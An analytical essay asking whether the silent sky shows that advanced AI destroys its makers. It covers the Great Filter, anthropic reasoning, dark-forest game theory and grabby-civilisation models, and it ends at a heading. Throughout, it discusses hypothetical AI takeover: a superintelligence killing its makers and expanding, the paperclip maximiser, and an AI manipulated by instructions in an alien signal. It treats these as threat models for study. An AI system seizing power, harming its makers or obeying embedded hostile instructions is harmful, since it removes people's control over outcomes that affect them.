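We can't tell from the evidence whether civilisations at our own level are common, because the galaxy could contain thousands of them without our knowing. The claim that advanced AI destroys its makers assumes that many civilisations have got far enough to build it. The silence can't be evidence for that assumption, since we would see the same silence if hardly any civilisations had ever existed. Searches have also found no sign of a hostile neighbour or an approaching rival that would give humanity a deadline for building superintelligence.

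The probability that we are alone depends so much on the choice between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) that we can't safely use a single figure. Given the ranges from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, it would be reasonable to plan as though we were probably alone in the Milky Way. Under SIA, it would be reasonable to expect other civilisations, perhaps including swarms that already occupy a large part of the universe.

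## Does the empty sky show that advanced AI destroys its makers?

The economist Robin Hanson introduced the idea of the filter in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine stages between dead matter and a civilisation that visibly spreads among the stars. They are a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and the settlement of space. At least one of these steps must be much less likely than it looks. If we have already passed it, we were lucky, and we can infer little about our future from the empty sky. If it is still ahead of us, we should expect to fail at it, as nearly every civilisation before us did.

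Even a small part of the filter would ruin our prospects if it lay ahead of us. In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson notes that we can see more than 10²⁰ old stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so a star's chance of doing so is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. If the steps still ahead of us account for only a tenth of that exponent, our own chance of becoming such a civilisation is 1 in 10², or 1 per cent.

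This is why Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it would presumably have begun on millions of others in the galaxy, so the origin of life couldn't be the filter. Fossils of more complex creatures would be worse news, because they would rule out more of the steps we have already passed as the filter. But as Hanson points out, we would learn little if life had started on one planet and spread to the other.

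Finding bacteria on Mars still wouldn't show that we are probably doomed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 40 per cent chance that it is a later step in our past, and a 20 per cent chance that it is ahead of us. With these invented numbers, ruling out the origin of life raises the chance that the filter is ahead of us to 33 per cent. The later steps in our past include the appearance of complex cells, which took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as we know, happened only once.

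Few disasters could be a filter on their own. Some civilisations would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck, and a thousand-year collapse would only delay a civilisation with billions of years to spare. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always ruins it. His list of possible catastrophes includes a superintelligence with destructive goals.

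### Garrett's argument

Garrett assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they develop AI early on. The danger begins before the AI is superintelligent, when rival groups use it in weapons and defence systems. Its rapid decisions could turn a limited conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. A civilisation that survives this stage then faces the danger of superintelligence itself.

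Living on several planets would help, because if disaster struck one, people on the others would survive and could learn from it. People could even test advanced AI on distant outposts. But Garrett expects every civilisation to develop advanced AI before it settles other planets. Software can improve with few physical constraints, while settling another planet requires large amounts of energy, new materials, and solutions to medical and political problems. Superintelligence may be only decades away on Earth, but a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere could take centuries. Garrett infers from this that a civilisation typically communicates by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

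In the Drake equation, the number of civilisations is that lifetime, L, multiplied by the rate at which new ones appear. The astronomical factors in that rate come to about 0.1 a year and are fairly well established. Garrett uses a combined value of 0.1 for the biological and social factors too, so the number of civilisations transmitting at any one time is

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L.

If L is between 100 and 200 years, N is one or two. It would then be no surprise that astronomers have heard nothing, since their most sensitive telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time. This is why Garrett calls for regulating AI quickly.

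The result depends on the second 0.1. Garrett calls it highly optimistic and says biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the true value were one in a million, N would be L divided by ten million. Even if civilisations lasted a million years, there would then be about a 90% chance that nobody else in the galaxy was transmitting, so AI wouldn't be needed to explain the silence.

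Radio silence also doesn't show that L is as short as 200 years. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, Garrett's formula would give 100 of them, and the searches so far could easily have missed 100 civilisations like ours. The stronger evidence is that nobody has filled the galaxy with machines, which is very hard to explain on Garrett's optimistic figures. At 0.01 a year, a new civilisation appears every century, so about 50 million would have arisen in the past five billion years. If one in a million had escaped destruction and expanded, there would have been 50 expanding civilisations, any of which could have filled the galaxy by now.

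### Why don't we see the machines?

A superintelligence that killed its makers would survive them. It could use the energy of its star, build probes and spread through the galaxy, probably more easily than its makers could have. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to interstellar travel. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that our searches should then detect the activities of such a machine culture. In a comment below the article, one reader criticised Garrett for expecting AI to help with space exploration but never to explore on its own.

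The objection is much older than Garrett's paper. In 2010 Hanson credited it to Katja Grace, who now studies the risks of AI, and summed it up as "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make them turns everything within reach into paperclips. Such an AI would be catastrophic for its makers, but their star would have passed the entire Great Filter, because it would have produced something that visibly expands.

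An empty sky is equally strong evidence against friendly and unfriendly AI that expands. If civilisations were common and their AI usually expanded, we would see the results whether one civilisation in ten lost control of its AI or nine in ten did. We can infer from the empty sky that such expansion has been rare, but not how often the AI driving it would be friendly, which is what people most want to know when they decide how carefully to build superintelligence.

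*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") argues that anyone confident that such an AI is the main danger should think that most of the filter is behind us. If civilisations like ours were common and often lost control of expanding AI, we would see the results. Believing that hostile AI is a serious threat is therefore a reason to believe that civilisations are rare, and someone who holds both beliefs can't cite the silence as evidence for the threat.

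Miller (2019), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that convincing evidence for both a filter ahead of us and an unfriendly AI should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one. We can fall victim to at most one of these dangers, so if the same kind of reasoning produced both warnings, that would be a reason to trust neither. The paper's central idea, that the sky's silence makes an expanding AI less likely, goes back at least to Grace's work in 2010.

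### Could AI destroy its makers and leave no trace?

AI could still be the filter if it nearly always destroyed its makers without expanding afterwards. Garrett's nuclear war would fit this description, since it happens before the machines can operate without their makers. But it would have to destroy every civilisation so thoroughly that none ever recovered, even over millions of years, so a war that left a few million survivors wouldn't be enough.

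A superintelligence might also have no wish to expand. If its makers told it to produce exactly a trillion paperclips, it might kill them, finish the job and switch itself off. But most motives for an AI to kill its makers are also motives to expand. An AI that wants resources will find far more of them beyond its home planet, and one that wants to be safe from interference has a reason to spread out. To kill its makers and then stay home, an AI would need a goal ambitious enough to put them in its way but limited enough that it had no reason to expand.

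*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) forecasts that low birth rates will reduce humanity to about ten million people by the middle of the 26th century and to 10,000 by about the year 3000. It suggests that if other civilisations shrink in the same way, their machines may remain tools that never become conscious and that stop working once nobody is left to use them. But Hart and Tipler's self-copying probes would need raw materials and working software, not consciousness, and would outlast their makers. The forecast also requires birth rates to stay low for centuries in every group, although any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population.

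The machines might be expanding in ways we can't detect, perhaps with small probes that leave stars untouched. Or they might expand so fast that they arrive soon after the first light from their activities. We would then have to live in a region they hadn't reached yet, as in Kipping's model of self-copying swarms. Hostile AI could be common in either case, but it wouldn't be the Great Filter, because every civilisation it destroyed would have given rise to an expanding one.

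Some civilisations might die in nuclear wars, others might build an AI that switched itself off, and others might live for ever under machines that kept them at home. But the outcomes in which nothing visibly expands must together account for practically every civilisation that reaches our stage. This makes AI a much less natural candidate for the filter than it first appears, because the superintelligences that worry people most are ambitious and would probably expand visibly.

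### How far should the silence change our minds?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that every civilisation that develops advanced AI destroys itself with it and leaves nothing that expands. They also think there is an independent 50 per cent chance that civilisations are too rare for any to be near enough to see. The sky will look empty if either is true, and we can assume for now that it won't otherwise.

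The chance that neither is true is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 per cent, which leaves a 52.5 per cent chance of silence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the AI hypothesis given the silence is

0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

So the silence nearly doubles the probability of the AI hypothesis. But for someone who was already 90 per cent confident that civilisations are rare, the probability of silence would have been 90.5 per cent, and observing it would have raised the probability of the AI hypothesis only to 5.5 per cent.

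The assumption that we would certainly see another civilisation is too strong, since civilisations might stay at home, expand quietly or die of something other than AI. The last column of the table therefore uses a 30 per cent chance of silence when neither hypothesis is true.

| Initial probability that civilisations are rare | AI hypothesis after the silence | With a 30% chance of silence for other reasons |
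|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 12% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The silence is strong evidence for the AI hypothesis only in the top row, for someone who was nearly certain that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. Since nobody knows how easily life begins, that much confidence is hard to justify.

Our own risk from AI changes even less in proportion, because AI could destroy us without destroying everyone else. Suppose that it would certainly destroy us if the hypothesis is true, and has a 10 per cent chance of doing so if it is false. The overall risk before looking at the sky is then 14.5 per cent. If rarity is the only other explanation for the silence, the risk rises to 18.6 per cent when the initial probability that civilisations are rare is 50 per cent, and to 15 per cent when it is 90 per cent. People who worry about AI because of how developers build and test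 it therefore have little reason to revise their estimates after looking at the sky.

### Grace's argument for a filter ahead

So far, the example has treated our existence as no evidence about how common civilisations are. But our existence is very strong evidence under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives extra weight to hypotheses with more observers in our position. Katja Grace used SIA in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010) to argue that most of the filter probably lies in our future.

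Her argument uses three planets and three stages of development: life, a civilisation like ours, and the settlement of space. One planet always reaches the last stage, and the filter stops the other two. Only one planet reaches our stage if the filter comes before life or before intelligence, but all three do if it comes just before the settlement of space.

Suppose the three positions seem equally likely at first. We know we are at the middle stage, so SIA weights each position by the number of planets that would reach that stage. The odds become 1 : 1 : 3, which gives a 60 per cent probability that the filter is ahead. With a million planets instead of three, the odds would be 1 : 1 : 1,000,000.

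Hanson found this argument convincing enough to "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk, as he wrote in *Very Bad News* (2010). *SIA won't doom you*, whose author had at first accepted the argument, objects that it ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so we should count only the civilisations that reach our stage at about this date. But if the early steps are easy, there should usually be more of these civilisations too. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised a different objection, which its author later withdrew.

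Suppose, in the earlier example, that there are a thousand times as many civilisations like ours if civilisations are common than if they are rare. If someone starts with a 50 per cent probability that civilisations are rare and allows no other reasons for silence, SIA raises the probability of the AI hypothesis from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance of silence for other reasons, it rises only to 15 per cent. This is because SIA favours every explanation on which civilisations are common, including harmless ones such as quiet expansion. Grace's argument is therefore stronger evidence that civilisations like ours are common than that any particular thing is about to kill us.

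Another possible problem with SIA is that, taken to its limit, it implies that we live in a computer simulation. A commenter on *Very Bad News* mentioned that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had considered the argument and largely dismissed it for this reason. If advanced civilisations could simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, SIA would favour hypotheses on which they do so, because those hypotheses include by far the most observers in our position. The sky we see might then be part of the simulation, and its emptiness would be weak evidence about real civilisations.

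Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily remove the worry. In the thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applied three mutually incompatible principles of anthropic reasoning. All three made human extinction more likely than it would otherwise seem, although the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gave different results under some assumptions.

### Can Grace's argument favour speed?

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace concluded that we should be much less confident that AI will explode in power and spread through space. If our AI is going to take over the reachable universe, then nobody nearby has done so before us, and we are probably the only civilisation in our position in this region, which SIA counts heavily against.

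Under SSA, whether we should expect an AI takeover depends on who counts as an observer. If AIs count, we should strongly expect no takeover, because a takeover would create so many AIs that we would be very unlikely to find ourselves among the early humans. If only humans count, we should expect a takeover, because one that ended humanity soon would make our place in human history more typical.

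Someone who accepts SIA could use this to argue for speed. If an AI takeover is unlikely and the filter is still ahead, other dangers must be much worse than they look. Hanson's remaining candidates include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. Superintelligence might protect us from several of these, and in the earlier model of launch timing, a higher background risk made the optimal delay much shorter. On this view, superintelligence would get us past the filter, and each year without it leaves us exposed to these dangers.

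But SIA makes an expanding superintelligence equally unlikely whether it is friendly or hostile. If building superintelligence reliably protected civilisations from other dangers, earlier ones would have built it and filled the galaxy. The sky looks empty, so either nearly all of them died before they could build it, or building it didn't lead them to expand. In the second case, it might have destroyed both them and itself, an outcome that SIA makes more likely. So even someone who accepts SIA can't simply lower their estimate of the risk from building superintelligence and raise their estimate of every other risk.

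The argument for speed is more plausible in the first case. If most civilisations die of engineered pandemics a few years before they would have built superintelligence, then hurrying could save us. But it would be odd for a danger to strike millions of civilisations within so short a period and almost never after they had built superintelligence. Some protections also don't require superintelligence. Hanson himself called for more and better refuges, which would help against pandemics and nuclear war, though not against a worldwide totalitarian government. He also doubted that any of the listed dangers would end all advanced life on Earth, and still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter was behind us, perhaps at the origin of life.

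Garrett's call for regulation has a similar problem. If AI has destroyed nearly all of 50 million civilisations, some of them must have noticed the danger and tried to regulate AI, and hardly any succeeded. Garrett says regulation on Earth, too, will be "very difficult, if not impossible". Regulation has a better chance of working if Garrett is wrong about the filter and AI is merely dangerous.

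## Would hidden hostile civilisations be a reason to build superintelligence first?

Other civilisations might survive their own AI and then keep quiet because they are afraid of each other. The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave this idea its name in *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest of armed hunters who move silently and shoot anyone they find. If the galaxy is like that, the sky looks empty because any civilisation that revealed itself has been destroyed.

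Liu's characters begin with two axioms, that every civilisation wants above all to survive, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, turned the novel's reasoning into game theory, checked the proofs by computer, and found that these axioms are not enough to produce a dark forest. Two civilisations that competed for matter could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, or if attacks nearly always failed. Liu reaches the dark forest by adding mutual suspicion and sudden technological leaps.

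### Suspicion and sudden leaps

A civilisation can't know what another one intends, because a hostile civilisation could send the same friendly messages as a peaceful one. Distance makes this worse, since a question and its answer take 200 years if the two are 100 light years apart. Even a peaceful civilisation might attack because it fears an attack, or because it thinks the other fears one from it. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.

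A weak neighbour can also become dangerous before anyone notices. PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* (2024), an episode of a science programme, gives the example of computing power, which would grow about a quadrillion-fold in a century at the pace of Moore's law. An observer 100 light years away would see a civilisation as it was a century earlier, so one that looks harmless may already be dangerous, and waiting to find out could be fatal.

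These premises support hiding much better than striking. In Ou's model, broadcasting is a mistake if the extra risk of extinction outweighs the benefits of contact and the drawbacks of hiding combined. Suppose that broadcasting makes a civilisation one percentage point more likely to be found, and that being found adds ten percentage points to its risk of extinction. Broadcasting then adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, which is a large risk to take for contact. The argument for hiding holds even if only a few civilisations are hostile.

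### Naudé's case for speed

Naudé's argument for faster AI starts from the same premises. If AI on Earth is likely to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, the same has probably happened elsewhere, so any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI. It might be a few million years ahead of us, and Naudé expects that it could hide from us and easily destroy us from a distance. Holding back AI could therefore leave us unable to detect such an enemy or defend ourselves.

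Naudé presents this as a thought experiment and accepts that its assumptions may be wrong. The paper appeared in 2023, and again in 2024 in a Cambridge University Press volume that Naudé co-edited. It uses two games, based on earlier work by Shehab Yasser, to support the claim that aliens would attack.

In one game, Earth doesn't know about a civilisation at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and has to decide whether to broadcast. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth a loss, L, and the aliens a gain, g, which Naudé describes as the value of averting a possible future attack by Earth. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides, so the aliens strike if Earth broadcasts. Earth can foresee this, so it stays silent.

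The other game begins after the aliens have discovered Earth. They can strike, in which case they again gain g and Earth loses L, or they can do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth can strike, gaining g while they lose L, or it can also do nothing, which leaves both sides with zero. Earth prefers g to zero, so it would strike. The aliens must therefore choose between gaining g and losing L, and they strike first. They would strike even if they were certain that Earth would leave them alone, because g is still more than zero.

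In both games, the choices are the same whether L, the loss from being destroyed, is one unit or infinite. Striking is best because the payoffs give the striker a gain and no losses. The striker's weapon uses no resources and never misses, nobody retaliates, and no third party sees where the attack came from. The payoffs also leave out any benefit from making friends, so broadcasting can never be better than silence.

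### What happens if a strike has a price?

Suppose that a side that strikes loses a small amount, K, and gains nothing. The second game then ends in peace. On the last move, Earth would lose K by striking, so it refrains. The aliens can foresee that, so they don't strike either.

Naudé could reply that safety from Earth is worth more than the cost of a weapon. But the second game already includes Earth's chance to attack, so g counts that danger twice if it has the same meaning there. A better model would drop g and make the aliens unsure what Earth will do. If they think there is a probability p that Earth will destroy them, they should strike when p × L is greater than K. Since L is the loss of their whole civilisation, even a small p might be enough.

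The episode from PBS Wisconsin treats the loss from being destroyed, L, as infinite and the downside of striking as finite. Any chance of being destroyed then outweighs that downside, so a civilisation should always destroy any other it finds. But if a strike has even a tiny chance of revealing the striker to someone who would destroy it, the expected loss from striking is also infinite, and the calculation no longer favours either choice.

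With a finite loss, the comparison works again. If a strike has a probability e of getting the striker killed, it pays only when

p > e + K / L.

A civilisation considering a strike has to judge whether attacking is more dangerous than leaving its target alone. Naudé mentions that a civilisation would hesitate to strike in case it revealed its location, but neither game includes this risk.

Ou's model includes one such risk. A strike succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success. If r is the probability that the other side will strike, the risk of death is r × q from waiting and (1 − q) × q from striking. Ignoring the cost of the weapon, striking is safer only if r is greater than 1 − q. A civilisation whose strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time should therefore attack if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of being attacked, while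 one whose strikes succeed half the time should attack only if it sees more than a 50 per cent chance.

The chain of suspicion doesn't necessarily end in war, either. Suppose that strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and that 10 per cent of civilisations would attack regardless. A peaceful civilisation would strike only if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance of being attacked. If all the peaceful ones are alike and know this, each sees only a 10 per cent chance of being attacked, and none of them strikes. But if each expects the others to strike, they all will, so war and peace are both stable. Ou finds that striking is the safer bet here for a civilisation that has no idea what the other peaceful ones will do.

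Ou also simulated a hundred civilisations with the same numbers and had survivors pass on their habits. Striking almost disappeared in all twelve runs, because most of the civilisations that strikers found had not found the strikers. Destroying a neighbour that doesn't know you exist removes little danger and may reveal you to others.

A second simulation fits Naudé's argument better. Civilisations in it grew at different rates and reasoned about whether to attack. Peaceful ones struck 68 per cent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1 per cent of their equals and none that were stronger. Most new civilisations did not last long, so becoming strong quickly would be valuable in such a galaxy. But the result depended on attackers losing little by striking. When Ou raised that loss from 0.05 to 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, strikes nearly stopped.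 Ou describes both simulations as illustrations rather than evidence about the universe.

### Could unseen civilisations keep the peace?

Naudé's games have two players, as does the game in *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018). That paper applies a Cold War model to first contact, where mutual distrust could lead each side to attack. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that adding more players could remove this danger. Finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there were many others we hadn't found. Since these civilisations had not wiped each other out, something might be preventing attacks, and two civilisations that both believed this would have less reason to strike first.

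Jebari and Asker don't identify what prevents the attacks, but one possibility is fear of witnesses that could retaliate. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes a 2013 argument by Janne Korhonen that an attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them, destroy them completely, and avoid retaliation from any civilisation it has missed. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, its chance of succeeding at all four is about 81 per cent. Few governments would start a war with a 19 per cent risk of annihilation if they could stay hidden instead.

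Dam proves a more general result about decisions in which an unseen party might attack or help. Even a civilisation that faces a known aggressor can't be certain that striking first is better, because a witness might punish the strike. In Dam's example over a short period, the civilisation must put the chance of an unseen party acting at 44.5 per cent or less for striking to be the better choice whatever else it believes. Over two hundred steps, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

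But the same result undermines confident arguments for restraint. In one of Dam's examples, striking happens to protect the striker. The strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks at once and usually fails. Because that attack could succeed, a strong enemy with only one shot is slightly less likely to find the striker still alive, which is just enough to make it fire at someone else. The striker survives an average of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam therefore recommends neither striking nor holding back.

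### Is the forest really dark?

In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) doubts that civilisations could hide. Space is mostly transparent, he argues, so an advanced civilisation could build large telescopes, look at every star and destroy anyone it saw. Humans are already planning to use the Sun's gravity as a lens to see mountains and oceans on distant planets.

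Earth would have been easy to notice, because living things have kept oxygen in its atmosphere for more than two billion years, long enough for light to cross the galaxy thousands of times. A hostile civilisation that feared sudden leaps in technology would have had good reason to sterilise the planet while it held only microbes. Either no such civilisation has been in a position to do so, or hostile civilisations wait for signs of technology. Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet that nobody had destroyed, just as we could only have found ourselves in a galaxy that Kipping's swarms had missed.

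Smith also asks who does the killing if everyone is hiding. Smith accepts that fear of a few killers could make everyone else hide, as earlier science fiction writers had proposed, and objects only to Liu's claim that killing is rational for everyone. Naudé's argument for speed also works if the only killers are a few reckless civilisations, so this objection doesn't refute it.

But the hypothesis explains the silent sky only if the hostile civilisations are extremely thorough. They have to destroy every noisy civilisation before it settles more stars than they can reach, along with any self-copying probes it has launched. Finding one noisy civilisation that had lasted would show that survival doesn't require hiding. Astronomers have found none, which is also what we would expect if the galaxy were empty.

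### Would ten years make a difference?

Suppose the hypothesis is true anyway, and a hidden AI will eventually destroy us unless we build our own. Naudé says having our own would give us at least a small chance of survival. Whether that is a reason to build it soon rather than eventually depends on when the attack will come.

If the chance of an attack were one in a million each year, and superintelligence would always stop it, humanity without superintelligence would almost certainly die out within ten million years. But postponing superintelligence by ten years would add only a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction. In the earlier illustration of launch timing, a ten-year wait lowered the risk from the launch itself from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent, a reduction some 6,000 times as large as that added risk. To cancel this benefit, attacks would have to happen roughly once every 150 years on average.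 This calculation also assumes a perfect defence, while Naudé claims only a small chance that superintelligence would protect humanity.

Building superintelligence a decade sooner would also do little to close the technology gap that Naudé wants to narrow. If the aliens started three million years before us, hurrying by ten years would reduce their lead to 2,999,990 years. That would make little difference against an enemy that can easily destroy us from a distance.

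Older civilisations' lead might matter less if physics limits technology and any superintelligence reaches that limit within a few centuries. We could then catch up with them, and Ou's second simulation suggests that they would mostly leave an equal alone. This would make Naudé's argument more plausible, since superintelligence might protect us. But building it ten years earlier would help only if an attack came in the ten years before we would otherwise have been ready.

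*game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on ai*, a post on LessWrong, describes the choice as a balance between the risks of building an AI that doesn't share our aims and of falling behind in defence. It says the chance of meeting hostile aliens deserves consideration because it isn't zero. The chance that our own AI kills us isn't zero either, so we have to compare the sizes of the two risks. The post mainly uses the aliens to argue that a superintelligence would want humans as allies, partly because biological minds would make its strategy harder to predict. But it could also make its strategy harder to predict by using a random number generator.

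### How soon could an attack arrive?

An observer 1,000 light years away who looks at Earth today sees the year 1026, when nobody was sending radio signals. If our first detectable signals left in 1930, they will reach this observer in 2930. A strike launched at once would arrive in about 3930 if the weapon travelled at almost the speed of light, or in 4930 if it travelled at half that speed. In the faster case, building superintelligence in 2036 instead of 2046 would give us about 1,894 years to prepare instead of 1,884.

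| Distance of the observer | Our radio signals reach it | Earliest possible strike on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 55 light years | 1985 | 2040 |
| 100 light years | 2030 | 2130 |
| 1,000 light years | 2930 | 3930 |
| 10,000 light years | 11930 | 21930 |

For a strike at light speed to arrive between 2036 and 2046, the hostile civilisation would have to be between 53 and 58 light years away. That region contains about 740 of the Milky Way's more than 100 billion stars, based on Spahn and Teufl's figure of two million stars within 500 light years. A civilisation much closer than 53 light years that reacted immediately would already have attacked, and one more than 58 light years away would leave us time to build superintelligence even after a ten-year delay.

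This timetable applies only if radio signals provoke the attack. A hunter that noticed Earth's oxygen could have fired a million years ago, and its weapon might arrive at any time. It might also have left a probe in the solar system, which could react to us within hours. In either case, we have no particular reason to expect the attack in the next ten years, unless the probe is waiting for us to reach a certain level of technology. That level might be superintelligence, in which case building it would trigger the attack rather than prevent it.

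### Could superintelligence attract an attack?

According to the dark forest hypothesis, civilisations strike first because they fear that a weak neighbour will suddenly become powerful. Superintelligence is the clearest example of such a leap. Distant civilisations might see what a superintelligence built, such as solar collectors around the Sun or fleets of ships heading for other stars, even though they wouldn't see the computers.

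Naudé quotes a 2011 warning from Seth Baum and colleagues that humanity should avoid "the appearance of being a rapidly expansive civilization" because others might attack before humanity became a threat to them. Naudé repeats this advice in the conclusion and calls for radio silence, but also recommends faster AI and rapid economic growth so that humanity can expand into the galaxy, which would be hard to do without looking expansive. In Naudé's first game, a civilisation that makes itself visible is destroyed, and a project to enclose a star would be far more visible than a radio broadcast.

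If our own expansion would provoke the attack, delay would not reduce our time to prepare. Starting ten years later would also delay our detection and the arrival of the hunters' weapons by ten years. We would have just as long to build defences after becoming visible, and ten more years of safety research before that.

Expansion could also protect us. The episode from PBS Wisconsin describes an almost unstoppable weapon, a heavy object accelerated to a large fraction of the speed of light. But the episode assumes that the victims live on one planet or a handful. A civilisation spread over thousands of stars would be much harder to kill, and some survivors might retaliate. An expanding civilisation would be in most danger after its expansion became visible but before it had spread far enough. A civilisation that feared hunters might therefore want to prepare quietly for a long time and then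 spread very fast. Someone who wanted superintelligence for this plan would have no reason to rush the preparation.

There may also be less to fear from alien AI than the games imply. Naudé cites Joseph Gale and colleagues, who think superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other, since they didn't evolve by competing as humans did. Michael Lampton suggested that an advanced civilisation would have no reason to come here, because it could learn all it wanted with remote sensors and make whatever it needed at home. Both ideas are speculative, but so is the assumption that an AI millions of years old would attack others out of fear.

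### What about a hostile signal?

Aliens might attack by sending a message. Naudé describes a signal containing computer code that installs an alien AI on any computer that runs it, and another with instructions for a device that turns out to be a bomb. A message travels at the speed of light and could reach many civilisations at once. It would also reveal where it came from, so a civilisation that wanted to stay hidden would have to send it from far from home.

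Having our own superintelligence first might help, because it could study an alien message more carefully than we could, and people who already had a powerful AI would be less tempted to build one from alien instructions. But recording a radio signal doesn't run the code inside it, so people can protect themselves without superintelligence by storing a suspicious message on isolated computers and refusing to build anything it describes. Getting everyone to cooperate would be difficult, because anyone with a large enough radio telescope could receive the same message.

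More capable AI might even increase the danger. A message that no human could decode is harmless until someone builds a system that can decode it, and that system might then follow instructions in the message or be manipulated by it. Before giving an unexplained signal to an AI, astronomers could agree on who may analyse it and on which computers.

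## Are we racing other civilisations for the galaxies?

Other civilisations could deprive humanity of galaxies by settling them first, even if they never hid or attacked anyone. Naudé's other argument for speed relies on such rivals. Hanson and colleagues' model of "grabby" civilisations gives the most detailed estimate of how close they might be. It starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe.

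### Hard steps

The puzzle depends on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. By present estimates, Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and will stay habitable for roughly another billion, so we arrived in the last fifth of the time available. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If evolution normally needed far less time than a planet has, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it normally needs far more, so that most planets never produce intelligent life and the few that do, including Earth, often produce it late.

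On this view, our evolution included one or more hard steps, transitions so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a hard step takes a years on average, but the planet has only T years. The chance that the step happens in time is then about T/a. If n hard steps have to happen one after another, the chance that they all do is about

P = Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ),

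where n! is the number of orders in which n events could happen, only one of which works. The chance of success therefore grows as Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

The formula implies that on planets that succeed, the hard steps all take about equally long, even if some are much harder than others. A step that would normally take a trillion years has to fit into the same few billion years as one that would normally take 50 billion. With n hard steps, each takes on average 1/(n + 1) of the available time, and the same amount is left over at the end.

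Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n from Earth's history. Of about 5.4 billion habitable years, 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They use six as a middle value for the power in the formula and consider values from three to twelve plausible.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, then under the Tⁿ law with six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for 50 billion years would be about a million times as likely as Earth to produce a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should then arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

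Hanson and colleagues combined the law with estimates of when stars form and how long planets stay habitable to estimate how early today falls among the dates when civilisations should appear. With six hard steps, we are among the first 11 per cent even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent.

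They explain our early arrival with a deadline. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, a civilisation like ours can no longer begin, so none can begin during most of the long lives of small stars. Suppose a shop plans a year-long sale, and a randomly chosen customer turns out to have come on the second day. That would be surprising if the sale lasted all year, but not if the shop sold out on the third day.

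### Fitting the model to the sky

The model has only three numbers to set. The first is the power n, which comes from Earth's history.

The second is how often grabby civilisations begin. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming one within about ten million years, and that today is a typical date for one to start. Humanity doesn't have to become grabby for the estimate to work. They compare it to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without having to jump.

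They infer the third number, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilisation that began a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach us. Ships travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive only about 110 million years after the light, so few observers would live in the interval when they could see the civilisation coming. At 30 per cent of light speed, the interval would be more than two billion years, and we should expect to see huge alien territories in the sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

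These numbers are the basis for the estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. In the simulations, each civilisation eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

Most of the galaxies in this count are small, and the Milky Way has as many stars as a thousand average galaxies. By the same count, the reachable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies. If the model is right, humanity can expect to get at most about one in 1,300 of them, and perhaps as few as one in 400,000.

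### Were the steps really hard?

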